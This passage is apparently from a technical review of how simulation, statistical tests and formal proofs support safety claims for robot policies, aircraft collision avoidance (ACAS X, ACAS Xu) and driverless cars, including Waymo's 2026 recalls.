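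Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe each policy is. The evidence for the first claim is that simulation and reality ranked the three policies identically by safe success, in both tasks and both kinds of scene. But safe success also measures competence. The clutter simulations had no violations, so the simulated ranking there depended entirely on how often each policy completed the task.

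Violations alone give a much less reliable ranking. In simulation, one policy had fewer violations than another in six comparisons, all in the cabinet task. Only two of these differences held on the real robot. In the changed cabinet scenes, the order was completely reversed. GR00T N1.6 had the most violations in simulation and the fewest in reality. Having the fewest real violations didn't make it a good choice, because in 25 of its 30 real runs it neither broke the rule nor completed the task.

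The experiment is a limited test of simulators in general. It used one physical scene for each task, which only roughly matched the simulated one. A human operator judged the real runs, and an automatic monitor judged the simulated ones. Some of the disagreement may come from these differences. But engineers who test their own robots in simulation will often face similar mismatches, and they can't assume their simulator predicts violations any better until they have compared it with the real robot.

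Simulation is therefore more useful for choosing between policies than for estimating their risk. An engineer with ten candidate policies could use a simulator to discard those that rarely complete the task safely, then run real tests only on the rest. To choose the policy with the fewest violations, the engineer would need evidence that the simulator correctly ranks policies by violations, and ManiGuard's simulator did not rank them correctly.

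A simulator can also show how a policy might cause harm, even when the simulated frequency of that harm is wrong. In simulation, GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked over an object before opening the drawer, and it did the same on the real robot. An engineer who saw this in simulation could add a rule against it or train the policy to avoid it, without knowing how often it would happen.

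## Carrying a safety result from simulation to hardware

ManiGuard's clean simulated runs were a poor predictor of how often the same policies would break the safety rule on a real robot. Kim and colleagues argue that moving a policy from a simulator to a robot raises a question of evidence as well as performance. After the move, a robot may still place objects accurately but press on them harder than its force limit allows. It may still avoid collisions but have less room to recover from a mistake, or a safety mechanism may step in too late. An engineer who measures only task success on the real robot will miss all of these problems.

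An engineer can apply a simulated safety result to the real machine by measuring the simulator's errors and repeating the verification with those errors included. Alternatively, the engineer can test each new policy against data from the machine before the policy takes control.

### Widening the simulator by a measured gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compared real robots with a very simple simulator, in which a robot moves forwards at the commanded speed and turns at the commanded rate. Their method works as follows:

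1. They drive the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. They measure where the robot is one time step later and compare this with the simulator's prediction. The difference is one sample of the gap.
3. They repeat this N times and keep the largest difference.
4. They add a random disturbance, no larger than that difference, to every step of the simulator.
5. They test the controller on random runs in this widened simulator.

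The number of samples determines how much the largest difference covers. Suppose differences above some size G occur with probability ε. The chance that all N samples stay below G is (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the largest sample reaches G with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

When it does, a new difference exceeds the largest sample with probability at most ε. If ε is 1% and N is 300, (1 − ε)ᴺ is about 0.049, so the engineer can be about 95% confident that the largest sample covers at least 99% of new differences. Step 5 uses the zero-failure formula, so 300 runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 99%, also with 95% confidence.

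Akella and colleagues tested the method on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. For the wheeled robots, they used 600 samples to calculate a gap that should cover 99.5% of new differences. They checked it against 2,400 samples, and the gap covered at least that share. For the four-legged robot, they took only 100 samples, enough for 97%. They then tried at least ten sets of controllers in each widened simulator until one passed the test. Without further tuning, the chosen controllers completed 40 runs on the wheeled robots and 10 on the four-legged one, among randomly placed obstacles, with no failures.

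By themselves, these real runs are weak evidence. At 95% confidence, 40 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and 10 clean runs only those above about 26%. The 99% claim therefore depends on the argument from the simulator. Akella and colleagues state in their abstract that the method can make safe behaviour on the hardware as probable as an engineer likes, but their theorems cover only the measured gap and the runs in the widened simulator. They argue that a controller that does well in that simulator is likely to do well on the hardware, but they do not prove a bound for the hardware itself.

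One obstacle to such a proof is that the measured gap covers a single time step, whereas a run had up to 200. If the differences at each step were independent, a gap that covers 99.5% of them would cover every step in about 37% of 200-step runs. Most of the larger differences would probably be harmless, but the simulated tests did not include them.

The widened simulator also draws a new random disturbance at every step, so the disturbances partly cancel, whereas the errors of a real machine may all point the same way. Suppose a simulated vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 10 m/s, and measurements show that its predicted speed may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s after each step of 0.2 s. With random errors in both directions, the vehicle typically stops within 10 or 20 cm of the predicted 6.25 m. If it starts braking 6.6 m from an obstacle, it will very probably stop in time in all of 300 such runs.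 But a real vehicle whose brakes fall short by 0.1 m/s in every step slows at only 7.5 m/s², needs 6.67 m to stop and hits the obstacle, even though no error exceeds the measured limit. An engineer can guard against this by also simulating constant errors, or by calculating the reachable set, which includes the worst sequence of errors, as engineers do with a reachset-conformant model.

The choice of samples matters too. The 99.5% applies to random positions and commands, but a controller's commands are not random. If it mostly drives at full speed, and the simulator is least accurate at full speed, large errors will occur more often than in the samples. Akella and colleagues expect much of the future work to be on how to sample. An engineer can safely give random commands to a small robot in an empty arena, but not to a car in traffic.

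### Bounding the gap at every state

A single bound on the gap has to be large enough for the states where the simulator is least accurate, which makes the controller overcautious everywhere else. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces this number with a simulation-gap function that depends on the state and the command. The function bounds the difference between a detailed simulator and a simple mathematical model that is convenient for designing a controller.

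They compare the two at a grid of states and commands and train a small neural network to lie above all the differences. To cover the points between, they need a limit on how quickly the difference can change. Suppose the model and the simulator disagree by 0.05 m/s at a tested speed, no speed is more than 0.1 m/s from a tested one, and the disagreement changes by at most 0.2 m/s for each 1 m/s of speed. The disagreement at any untested speed nearby is then at most

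0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07 m/s.

This is closer to a proof than a random sample is, because it covers every state in the range. However, the limit on the rate of change is itself estimated from the data. If a wheel suddenly loses grip between two grid points, the difference can jump, and the estimate may be far too low.

In the main example, a wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed for the simple model alone hit an obstacle in the detailed simulator. A second controller, designed to handle the gap function as a bounded disturbance, reached the target. Collecting the data and fitting the function took about a day and a half for a robot described only by its position on the floor. Like other grid-based methods, this one soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

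The 2025 method assumes that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and command, but many simulators add random noise to sensors and motors. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller from an earlier method with the same assumption. They ran it 1,000 times from one starting state in a noisy simulator, and it collided 44 times. They then repeated every comparison between the simple model and the simulator 1,000 times, bounded the difference between the model and the simulator's average result, and designed a new controller, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

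The guarantee, which holds with about 96% probability, covers only the average path. If a robot drifts 20 cm to the left in half of its runs and 20 cm to the right in the other half, its average path runs down the middle of the corridor even if every run scrapes a wall. The published bound is also hard to reconcile with the result. It allows the robot's position to be wrong by about 11 cm after a step of 0.01 s, in which the robot can travel at most 1 cm. No controller could guarantee avoiding obstacles if errors of that size were always in the same direction. The 1,000 clean runs are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but they cover only one starting state in one simulator.

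Neither paper tests a real machine. The total error of the simple model satisfies

|machine − model| ≤ |machine − simulator| + |simulator − model|,

and a simulation-gap function bounds only the last term. Both papers assume that the simulator closely resembles reality, which makes the other term small. But the model and the simulator can share a mistake, as SPiDR's simulators can, and the gap between them then does not reveal it. Both papers leave measurements on real machines to future work.

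### How much safety a simplified model can lose

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, turn this kind of modelling error into a probability of failure. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Their training model leaves out the delay and treats the tilt as if it changed at once. On the full quadrotor, a separate controller follows the tilt that the policy requests. They proved that the probability of staying safe for the whole run is at least

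1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure in the simplified model, e₀ is the initial tilt error, and D is the total change in tilt that the policy commands during the run. A share β of each commanded change becomes new error, and a share α of any error remains one step later. L limits how much a one-unit error can change the probabilities of the quadrotor's next movement.

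Suppose δ is 2.5%, L is 0.1% per degree, β is 0.5, D is 40 degrees, and the initial error is zero. If half of each error remains after a step, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of 93.5%. If a slow controller leaves 90% of the error, the guarantee falls to 77.5%. An engineer can recover some of the lost probability by training with a smaller δ or by making the policy change its requests more gradually.

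Rabiei and colleagues tested a policy on a simulated quadrotor under many tilt controller settings, with 100 starting states for each. The quadrotor left the safe region only when the controller was both slow and weakly damped, so that the tilt kept swinging past its target. The trend agrees with the theorem, but the experiment does not check the bound. During training, the researchers limited the average share of unsafe steps, a looser requirement than the theorem's limit on their expected number. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model becomes exact once the tilt is right, so it does not cover wind or a damaged rotor.

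### Testing a policy before it acts

All of these methods try to describe the simulator's error. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, avoids this by testing the policy itself. It applies when a machine already has a safe policy, the baseline, and an engineer wants to replace it with a better one trained in simulation, the candidate. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost per run, with later costs discounted, is at most a chosen limit. The procedure is:

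1. The baseline operates the machine as usual, and a computer records its runs.
2. The computer trains a candidate in the simulator, without using the recorded runs, and then freezes it.
3. It uses the recorded runs to estimate what the candidate would have cost on the machine.
4. It calculates an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.
5. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate takes over. Otherwise the baseline keeps operating and supplies more runs, until the candidate passes or the computer gives up on it.
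6. A candidate that passes becomes the new baseline, and the procedure starts again.

The candidate therefore never controls the machine before it has passed.

Step 3 uses importance weights to correct for the difference in how often the two policies choose each action. In the earlier example of a vehicle on ice, the weights corrected for how often the vehicle met dangerous conditions. Suppose a vehicle can brake early or late at one point in each run, a near miss carries a penalty of 1, and the baseline has produced 1,000 runs.

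| Action | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Recorded runs | Near misses | Weighted near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 800 | 8 | 5 |
| Brake late | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 200 | 20 | 50 |

Each weight is the candidate's probability divided by the baseline's. The baseline had 28 near misses, a rate of 2.8%. Their weighted total is 55, so the candidate's estimated rate is 5.5%. Calculating the rate directly, by averaging the near-miss rates for late stops (10%) and early stops (1%), also gives 5.5%.

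The calculation works only if the baseline sometimes chooses the actions that the candidate prefers. A baseline that always brakes early provides no information about late braking. The baseline therefore has to choose its actions partly at random, which many safety controllers do not do.

In a run with many decisions, the weights multiply. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the baseline to choose each of 50 recorded actions, the run's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and that run can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess limit this by penalising candidates in training for departing far from the baseline and by capping the weights, at about 2.7 in their experiments. Dejavu therefore improves a policy in small steps.

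### Betting against an unsafe policy

The estimate of 5.5% comes from a finite number of runs, so the test needs an upper bound that allows for luck. Dejavu obtains one from an imaginary betting game. The computer starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's cost is below some value m. Costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After a run with cost Y, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − Y),

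where λ is the size of the bet.

Suppose m is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. A run without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a run with the maximum cost multiplies it by 0.55. If one run in ten has the maximum cost and the others have none, the true average cost is exactly 0.1, and the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. A higher average cost makes the average multiplier less than 1. In either case, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so if it does, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the average cost is below 0.1. Reaching 20 takes 62 runs if none has any cost, and each run with the maximum cost takes about 12 more cost-free runs to offset. The upper bound is the lowest value of m that we can rule out.

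The computer can check the capital after every batch of runs and stop as soon as it is high enough, without weakening the result, because the guarantee covers every point at which the test might stop. With a test of fixed length, the stated confidence would no longer be correct if an engineer checked the result early and then decided whether to continue.

A machine that keeps improving will need many tests, and each one adds another chance of a mistake. Thomas and colleagues developed an earlier test of this kind, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), in 2015. Tangri and Calliess point out that HCPI's probability of deploying at least one unsafe policy grows with the number of tests. Dejavu instead divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test receives half of the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, and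 the shares never add up to more than the whole. Dejavu also passes a successful test's share to later tests and reuses the recorded runs after a refusal, so it needs less data.

In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 2.5% chance that the first baseline was unsafe and a 7.5% chance of any later mistake. If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 90% chance that no deployed policy exceeds the limit, however long the machine operates.

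### Why a poor simulator costs data but not safety

Only step 2 uses the simulator, to produce a candidate. The later steps use real runs and the probabilities with which the two policies choose their actions. A badly wrong simulator may produce an unsafe candidate, but that candidate goes through the same test as any other.

A poor simulator does make the test slower. The number of runs needed depends mainly on the slack, the difference between the limit and the candidate's true expected cost. When random variation between runs is the main difficulty, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs. Suppose the limit in the braking example is a near-miss rate of 7% and the candidate's true rate is 5.5%, so the slack is 1.5 percentage points. A better simulator might have led to a candidate with a rate of 4%, which would have a slack of 3 points and need about a quarter of the runs.

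A candidate whose true cost is above the limit can pass only through the small chance of error that the engineer has allowed. If the simulator were useless, the computer would reject one candidate after another while the baseline stayed in control. The engineer would lose time and data, but the machine would be as safe as before.

### Dejavu on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. In the first, a simulated running robot had to move fast without exceeding 3.21 m/s. In the second, a robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards. The third was a game in which a player crosses a frozen lake and tries to avoid icy tiles. For each task, Tangri and Calliess trained candidates in a deliberately optimistic simulator and deployed them in a "production" environment with different physics. For example, the robots' motors were 10% to 30% stronger in production.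 They ran each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

| Method | Where it trains | Test before deployment | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | simulator | yes | met its guarantee | highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | simulator | no | stayed safe | lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | production data | yes | stayed safe | hardly improved |
| Constrained policy optimisation | production | no | often exceeded the limit | highest |

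SPiDR and Dejavu are hard to compare directly because they use the production environment differently. SPiDR used no production data for training, whereas Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps on the running task, or about 53 hours of continuous operation on a real robot that makes 50 decisions a second. However, Tangri and Calliess had to adjust SPiDR's penalty separately for each production environment by trying several values there, which could be unsafe on a real machine.

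All the production environments were simulators with altered settings, so the results show that the test works despite the specific errors Tangri and Calliess introduced. Testing only in simulation is less of a weakness here than it would be for a simulation-gap function, because the theorem makes no assumption about the simulator. But a real machine could violate the theorem's assumptions in ways that these environments did not.

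### What Dejavu requires

The two policies must overlap enough that no weight reaches the cap. If one does, the computer underestimates the candidate's cost, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess measured how much of the total weight remained after capping. The theorem requires 100%, but the averages were 80% for the running robot, 92% for the robot among hazards and 98% for the lake. The guarantee therefore did not strictly apply in any of the three tasks, so the safe results are experimental evidence rather than consequences of the theorem. An engineer can at least calculate this share from the recorded runs and distrust the test when it is low.

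The machine and its surroundings also have to stay the same. Dejavu assumes that runs are independent, that they start from a fixed range of situations, and that the physical laws do not change. If a car passed the test in summer, the guarantee does not extend to driving on ice. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many machines operate continuously rather than in separate runs, and that they change over time.

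The first baseline must also be safe, which an engineer can check by applying the same betting method to the baseline's own runs. A new machine has no such baseline, so someone must first find a safe policy another way, for example with a shield.

Finally, the guarantee limits only the average cost across runs. The running robot's cost was 1 for each step above the speed limit, with later steps discounted, and the permitted average was 5. A robot that exceeded the limit throughout a run would have a cost of about 100. It could do this in one run out of 20, obey the limit in the other 19, and still count as safe.

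A strict enough limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per run can control rare events too. Rabiei and colleagues reason that every run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If that number is at most 0.01, at least 99% of runs have no violation.

Proving such a small number takes a lot of data. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, with no discounting. With the cap on weights and the largest bets that Tangri and Calliess allow, it would take about 1,600 recorded runs, all crash-free, to show with 95% confidence that a candidate crashes in fewer than 1% of runs. Testing the candidate directly would take only 299 crash-free runs, but it would put an untested policy in control of the machine. To show a crash rate below one in a million, Dejavu would need about 16 million runs.

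### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Dejavu uses simulation only to train the candidate, although simulated runs can also make real tests more informative. A standard statistical method is to run the same scenarios in both places and use the simulator to reduce the random variation:

real average = simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result).

The engineer can calculate the first term precisely from many simulated runs. Only the second term needs runs on hardware. It corrects the simulator's average error, so the method does not assume that the simulator is accurate.

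The benefit depends on how strongly the paired results are correlated. Suppose a robot's clearance from obstacles varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 cm, both in the simulator and in reality. 100 real runs alone give the average clearance with a standard error of 1 cm. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.5 cm, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.45 cm. Matching that with real runs alone would take about 500 runs. If the correlation is 0.09, as it was for violations across ManiGuard's test conditions, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 13.5 cm, and the combined estimate is less precise than the estimate from real runs alone.

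Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, use paired runs to bound the worst case over many starting positions instead of the overall average. Their example is a self-balancing Segway, which must not lean more than 0.95 radians from the vertical. The safety margin is the difference between this limit and the furthest it leans in a run. They search the simulator for the starting position with the smallest expected margin, and search paired runs for the position where the simulated and true angles differ most. The true margin can be smaller than the simulated one only by as much as the angles differ. They also subtract an allowance for variation between runs:

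0.46 − 0.38 − 0.08 = 0 radians.

The Segway should therefore stay within its limit on average, even from the worst starting position, though with no margin. The procedure needed 128 tests of the true system, compared with 385 for a search that did not use the simulator. But the 385 tests gave a much better bound, a margin of 0.31 radians, with at least 92% confidence instead of 84%. The "true" Segway was just a noisier version of the simulator, so the example does not show how much a real Segway would differ from the simulator.

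Dejavu's test could also use simulated predictions directly. Tangri and Calliess considered subtracting a simulator's predicted cost from each recorded cost. Good predictions would reduce the variation, while poor ones could increase it but would not bias the result. Tangri and Calliess decided against the change because it would triple the range of values the test has to allow for. The betting method has to allow for the most extreme value in that range, so the wider range would make every test more conservative, including those in which the simulator did not help.

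Data from the real system can also guide the choice among policies trained in simulation. As and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers searched a collection of such policies for one that was safe and effective. This kind of search can adapt to the machine after only a few trials if the collection contains a suitable policy. But unlike Dejavu, it has to try policies on the machine as it searches, so its safety depends on predicting from earlier trials which policy is safe to try next.

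## Proof and simulation together in aircraft and driverless cars

When two airliners come dangerously close, a computer on board tells the pilots to climb or descend. Researchers have proved theorems about the newest version of this system, and its developers have simulated it in tens of millions of encounters. The results of proof and simulation can therefore be compared for a single system that regulators have approved.

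### A table that advises pilots

The older system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. Large aircraft have carried it since the mid-1990s. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions. But it raises many unnecessary alarms in crowded airspace, and small changes to its rules can have effects that are hard to predict.

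Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a large table of costs. Each entry gives the expected cost of one piece of advice in one situation, defined by variables including the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. A collision has a large cost and an alert a small one. A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision, assuming that the other aircraft moves randomly and the pilot responds after a random delay. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between entries and gives the advice with the lowest cost. An optimisation program found the policy, as with a trained neural network, and nobody can check the policy by reading it.

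### What the proofs covered

The property to prove is that two aircraft never have a near collision, which means coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out a safe region for each piece of advice rather than trying to verify the table directly. A safe region is the set of relative positions and speeds from which obeying the advice prevents a near collision. Together, the regions form a control envelope for the pilot.

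Their model assumes that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. It also assumes that the pilot begins to follow advice within a fixed delay, typically five seconds, and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g or more. Under these assumptions, they proved in KeYmaera X that no near collision occurs if every piece of advice comes from its safe region.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, head-on, and one receives advice to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. Accelerating upward at a quarter of g, it reaches that speed after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 ft. It needs another 2.4 seconds to reach 100 ft. If the pilot flies level during the five-second delay, the advice must come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. At a closing speed of 1,000 ft/s, they are then about two miles apart.

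Once the regions are proved, checking a table entry takes only arithmetic. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports a check of all 648.6 billion situations in a development version of the table. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice was outside its safe region although other advice would have been inside. The remaining 97.7% include situations in which no available advice would pass, so not all of them were safe.

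In one counterexample, advice from ACAS X creates a collision risk. An aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s towards an intruder that is 600 ft higher, descending at 25 ft/s and 20 seconds away. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft will pass about 560 ft above the intruder. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining 68 ft and passes the intruder with about 32 ft of vertical separation. The developers had already found this behaviour independently in simulation and were correcting it. A similar counterexample led them to improve how the system estimates the time until two aircraft meet.

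Many of the other counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X often waits and gives stronger advice later. The 2016 paper therefore verified larger regions, in which the first advice need not be safe for ever as long as later advice can correct it. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Jeannin and colleagues turned them into test encounters for the developers.

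Even within the model, the comparison covers only the table's entries, not the values interpolated between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test rather than a verification. It also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground or when both aircraft carry the system.

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the easiest to attack. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead lets the intruder manoeuvre freely within limits. It proves that the pilot can still avoid a near collision, but only if the intruder's acceleration is limited enough for the pilot's own aircraft to overcome, because no strategy can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

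### What the simulations added

A proof cannot show how often a counterexample would occur in real traffic, or whether preventing it is worth more alarms for pilots. To judge this, the developers needed a model of how aircraft encounter each other. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers built one from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The model captures which altitudes, speeds and turns tend to occur together, and generates new encounters with the same patterns.

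*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the official results for a later development version of ACAS X. ACAS X had 17% fewer near collisions than TCAS in 75 million encounters from one set, and 54% fewer in 100,000 much more dangerous encounters from another. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the encounters chosen, but ACAS X did better in every set and halved the number of alerts.

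Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft for failures and found 25 that could end in a near collision. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three pilots to fly the same vertical speed, so the aircraft never separated. The developers knew of this rare fault and were working on it. The proofs could not have revealed it because they cover only one intruder.

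Simulation also has gaps, which the developers reduced with flight tests. They flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, partly to check and correct the simulator. A nine-month trial in ordinary traffic then showed that some of the alerting and tracking software still needed changes.

The proofs and Lee and colleagues' simulations both assumed that the pilot obeys once the delay is over. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. More proofs or simulations that assumed obedient pilots would not have predicted this. Part of the remedy is a change in pilot procedures, which now give TCAS's advice priority over the controller's.

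### Ten properties of a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. Its table is so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space. These prototype networks became a standard test for verification tools, which usually check them against ten properties, as *UR4NNV* (2024) describes. Each property specifies what a network should output for a certain range of inputs. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), one property fails on 34 of the 45 networks.

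Passing all ten would not show that the aircraft avoid each other. One property, for example, requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It does not say whether the turn is early enough, or what happens when the network changes its advice a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together:

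1. They divided all the possible near collisions into small groups.
2. They traced each group back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there.
3. To make this feasible, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that a computer could run the networks on every rounded state.
4. If a path led back to a distance of more than ten nautical miles, where the system is not yet active, they had found a possible failure, and they refined the grid to see whether it also occurred without rounding.

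The researchers found collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. The ten properties were too few because nobody had proved that together they rule out collisions, not because the physics was uncertain. In the proofs for ACAS X, by contrast, one condition on the advice was enough because a theorem connects it to the aircraft's motion.

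Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that networks modelled on ACAS X are safe for aircraft whose motion stays within certain bounds. When they relaxed those bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

### Five rules for driverless cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, proposes a similarly small set of conditions for driverless cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS requires a car to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on its right of way, to be careful where it cannot see, and to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

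The paper turns these rules into formulas. For a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed u, the safe gap is

d > vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

Here ρ is the response time, a is the car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it then applies, and c is the maximum braking of the car ahead. The verified highway controller compares stopping distances in the same way.

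RSS guarantees that a car which follows the rules will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed them. A car that follows the rules can still be in a crash, because if it is boxed in on a motorway it cannot escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

The safe gap depends heavily on the choice of c. In the earlier highway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, b is 4 m/s² and c is 5 m/s². If ρ is 0.5 s and a is 2 m/s², the safe gap is 45 m. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the gap is 79 m, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, it decelerates faster than any value of c based on braking allows for, and the gap would have to be 135 m.

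In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) argue that allowing for the worst combination of slopes, surfaces and brakes could make a car far too cautious, and that safety sometimes cannot be guaranteed. They also found that comparing only where two vehicles stop can miss a collision before they stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind a truck at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 56.25 m to stop and the truck 50 m, so a gap of 6.25 m seems sufficient. But in the first 2.5 seconds, as both slow to 10 m/s, the car would gain 12.5 m on the truck, so it would hit the truck before then.

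Supporters of RSS reply that human drivers also rely on assumptions about each other, and that society should choose these assumptions openly. A 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of behaviour for which a safety model needs assumptions, but does not set their values. Koopman and colleagues suggest separate bounds for different conditions, such as wet and dry roads.

The reply is a reasonable account of blame but a weaker account of safety, because a passenger can die in a crash that somebody else caused. How often that happens depends on how often other drivers break the assumptions, which only road data can show.

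### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has that data but also uses simulation. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 32 of the 39 in which it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused all these crashes, so the test could not include mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

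The road record is now more informative. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference large enough to be convincing over this distance. For deaths, even 270 million miles without one would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million.

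The figure also combines many versions of the software, so it describes the average of past versions better than it does the next one. It counts only injuries, so it omits the most revealing failures of 2026.

On 11 April, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted its driving the next day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports these dates and that nobody was hurt. In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars to change their software, which was its sixth recall by Popa's count (*Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, 2026).

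The property that the car never enters a closed lane is easy to write and rules out these events. Whether checking it would have helped depends on the cause, and the federal regulator gave two. In some cases the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the car had recognised the closure, a shield could have removed the closed lane from its options, but the shield would also have needed a safe alternative for a car that was avoiding another hazard. In other cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, so a shield that relied on the same perception would have treated the lane as open. RSS has no rules about closed roads, so it would not have helped in either case if the cars kept their distance from everything around them.

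Simulation could have revealed either fault if somebody had thought to include the right scenario. Construction zones are common, and after 11 April an engineer could have reproduced the Phoenix closure exactly. But a test with signs on a ramp might not reveal how a car responds to a line of cones across a lane, like the one in May.

The same kind of failure happened again in the autumn when, according to Fortune, several Waymo cars entered another construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A rule against passing a police roadblock would have been easy to state, but it is hard for a car to recognise that a few slow police cars are a roadblock rather than ordinary traffic it may overtake.

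In May, Waymo had also recalled its fleet after a car drove into a flooded road. A limit on water depth is another simple property, but a car can enforce it only if it can determine the depth. A simulator could include floods, but it would have to reproduce how water appears in the car's sensor data. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports two further recalls, one of which still had no fix at the end of that month.

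### How much testing a proof can save

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine proofs and road miles into a single safety estimate. It starts with the engineer's confidence before testing and updates it as the car drives without failure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

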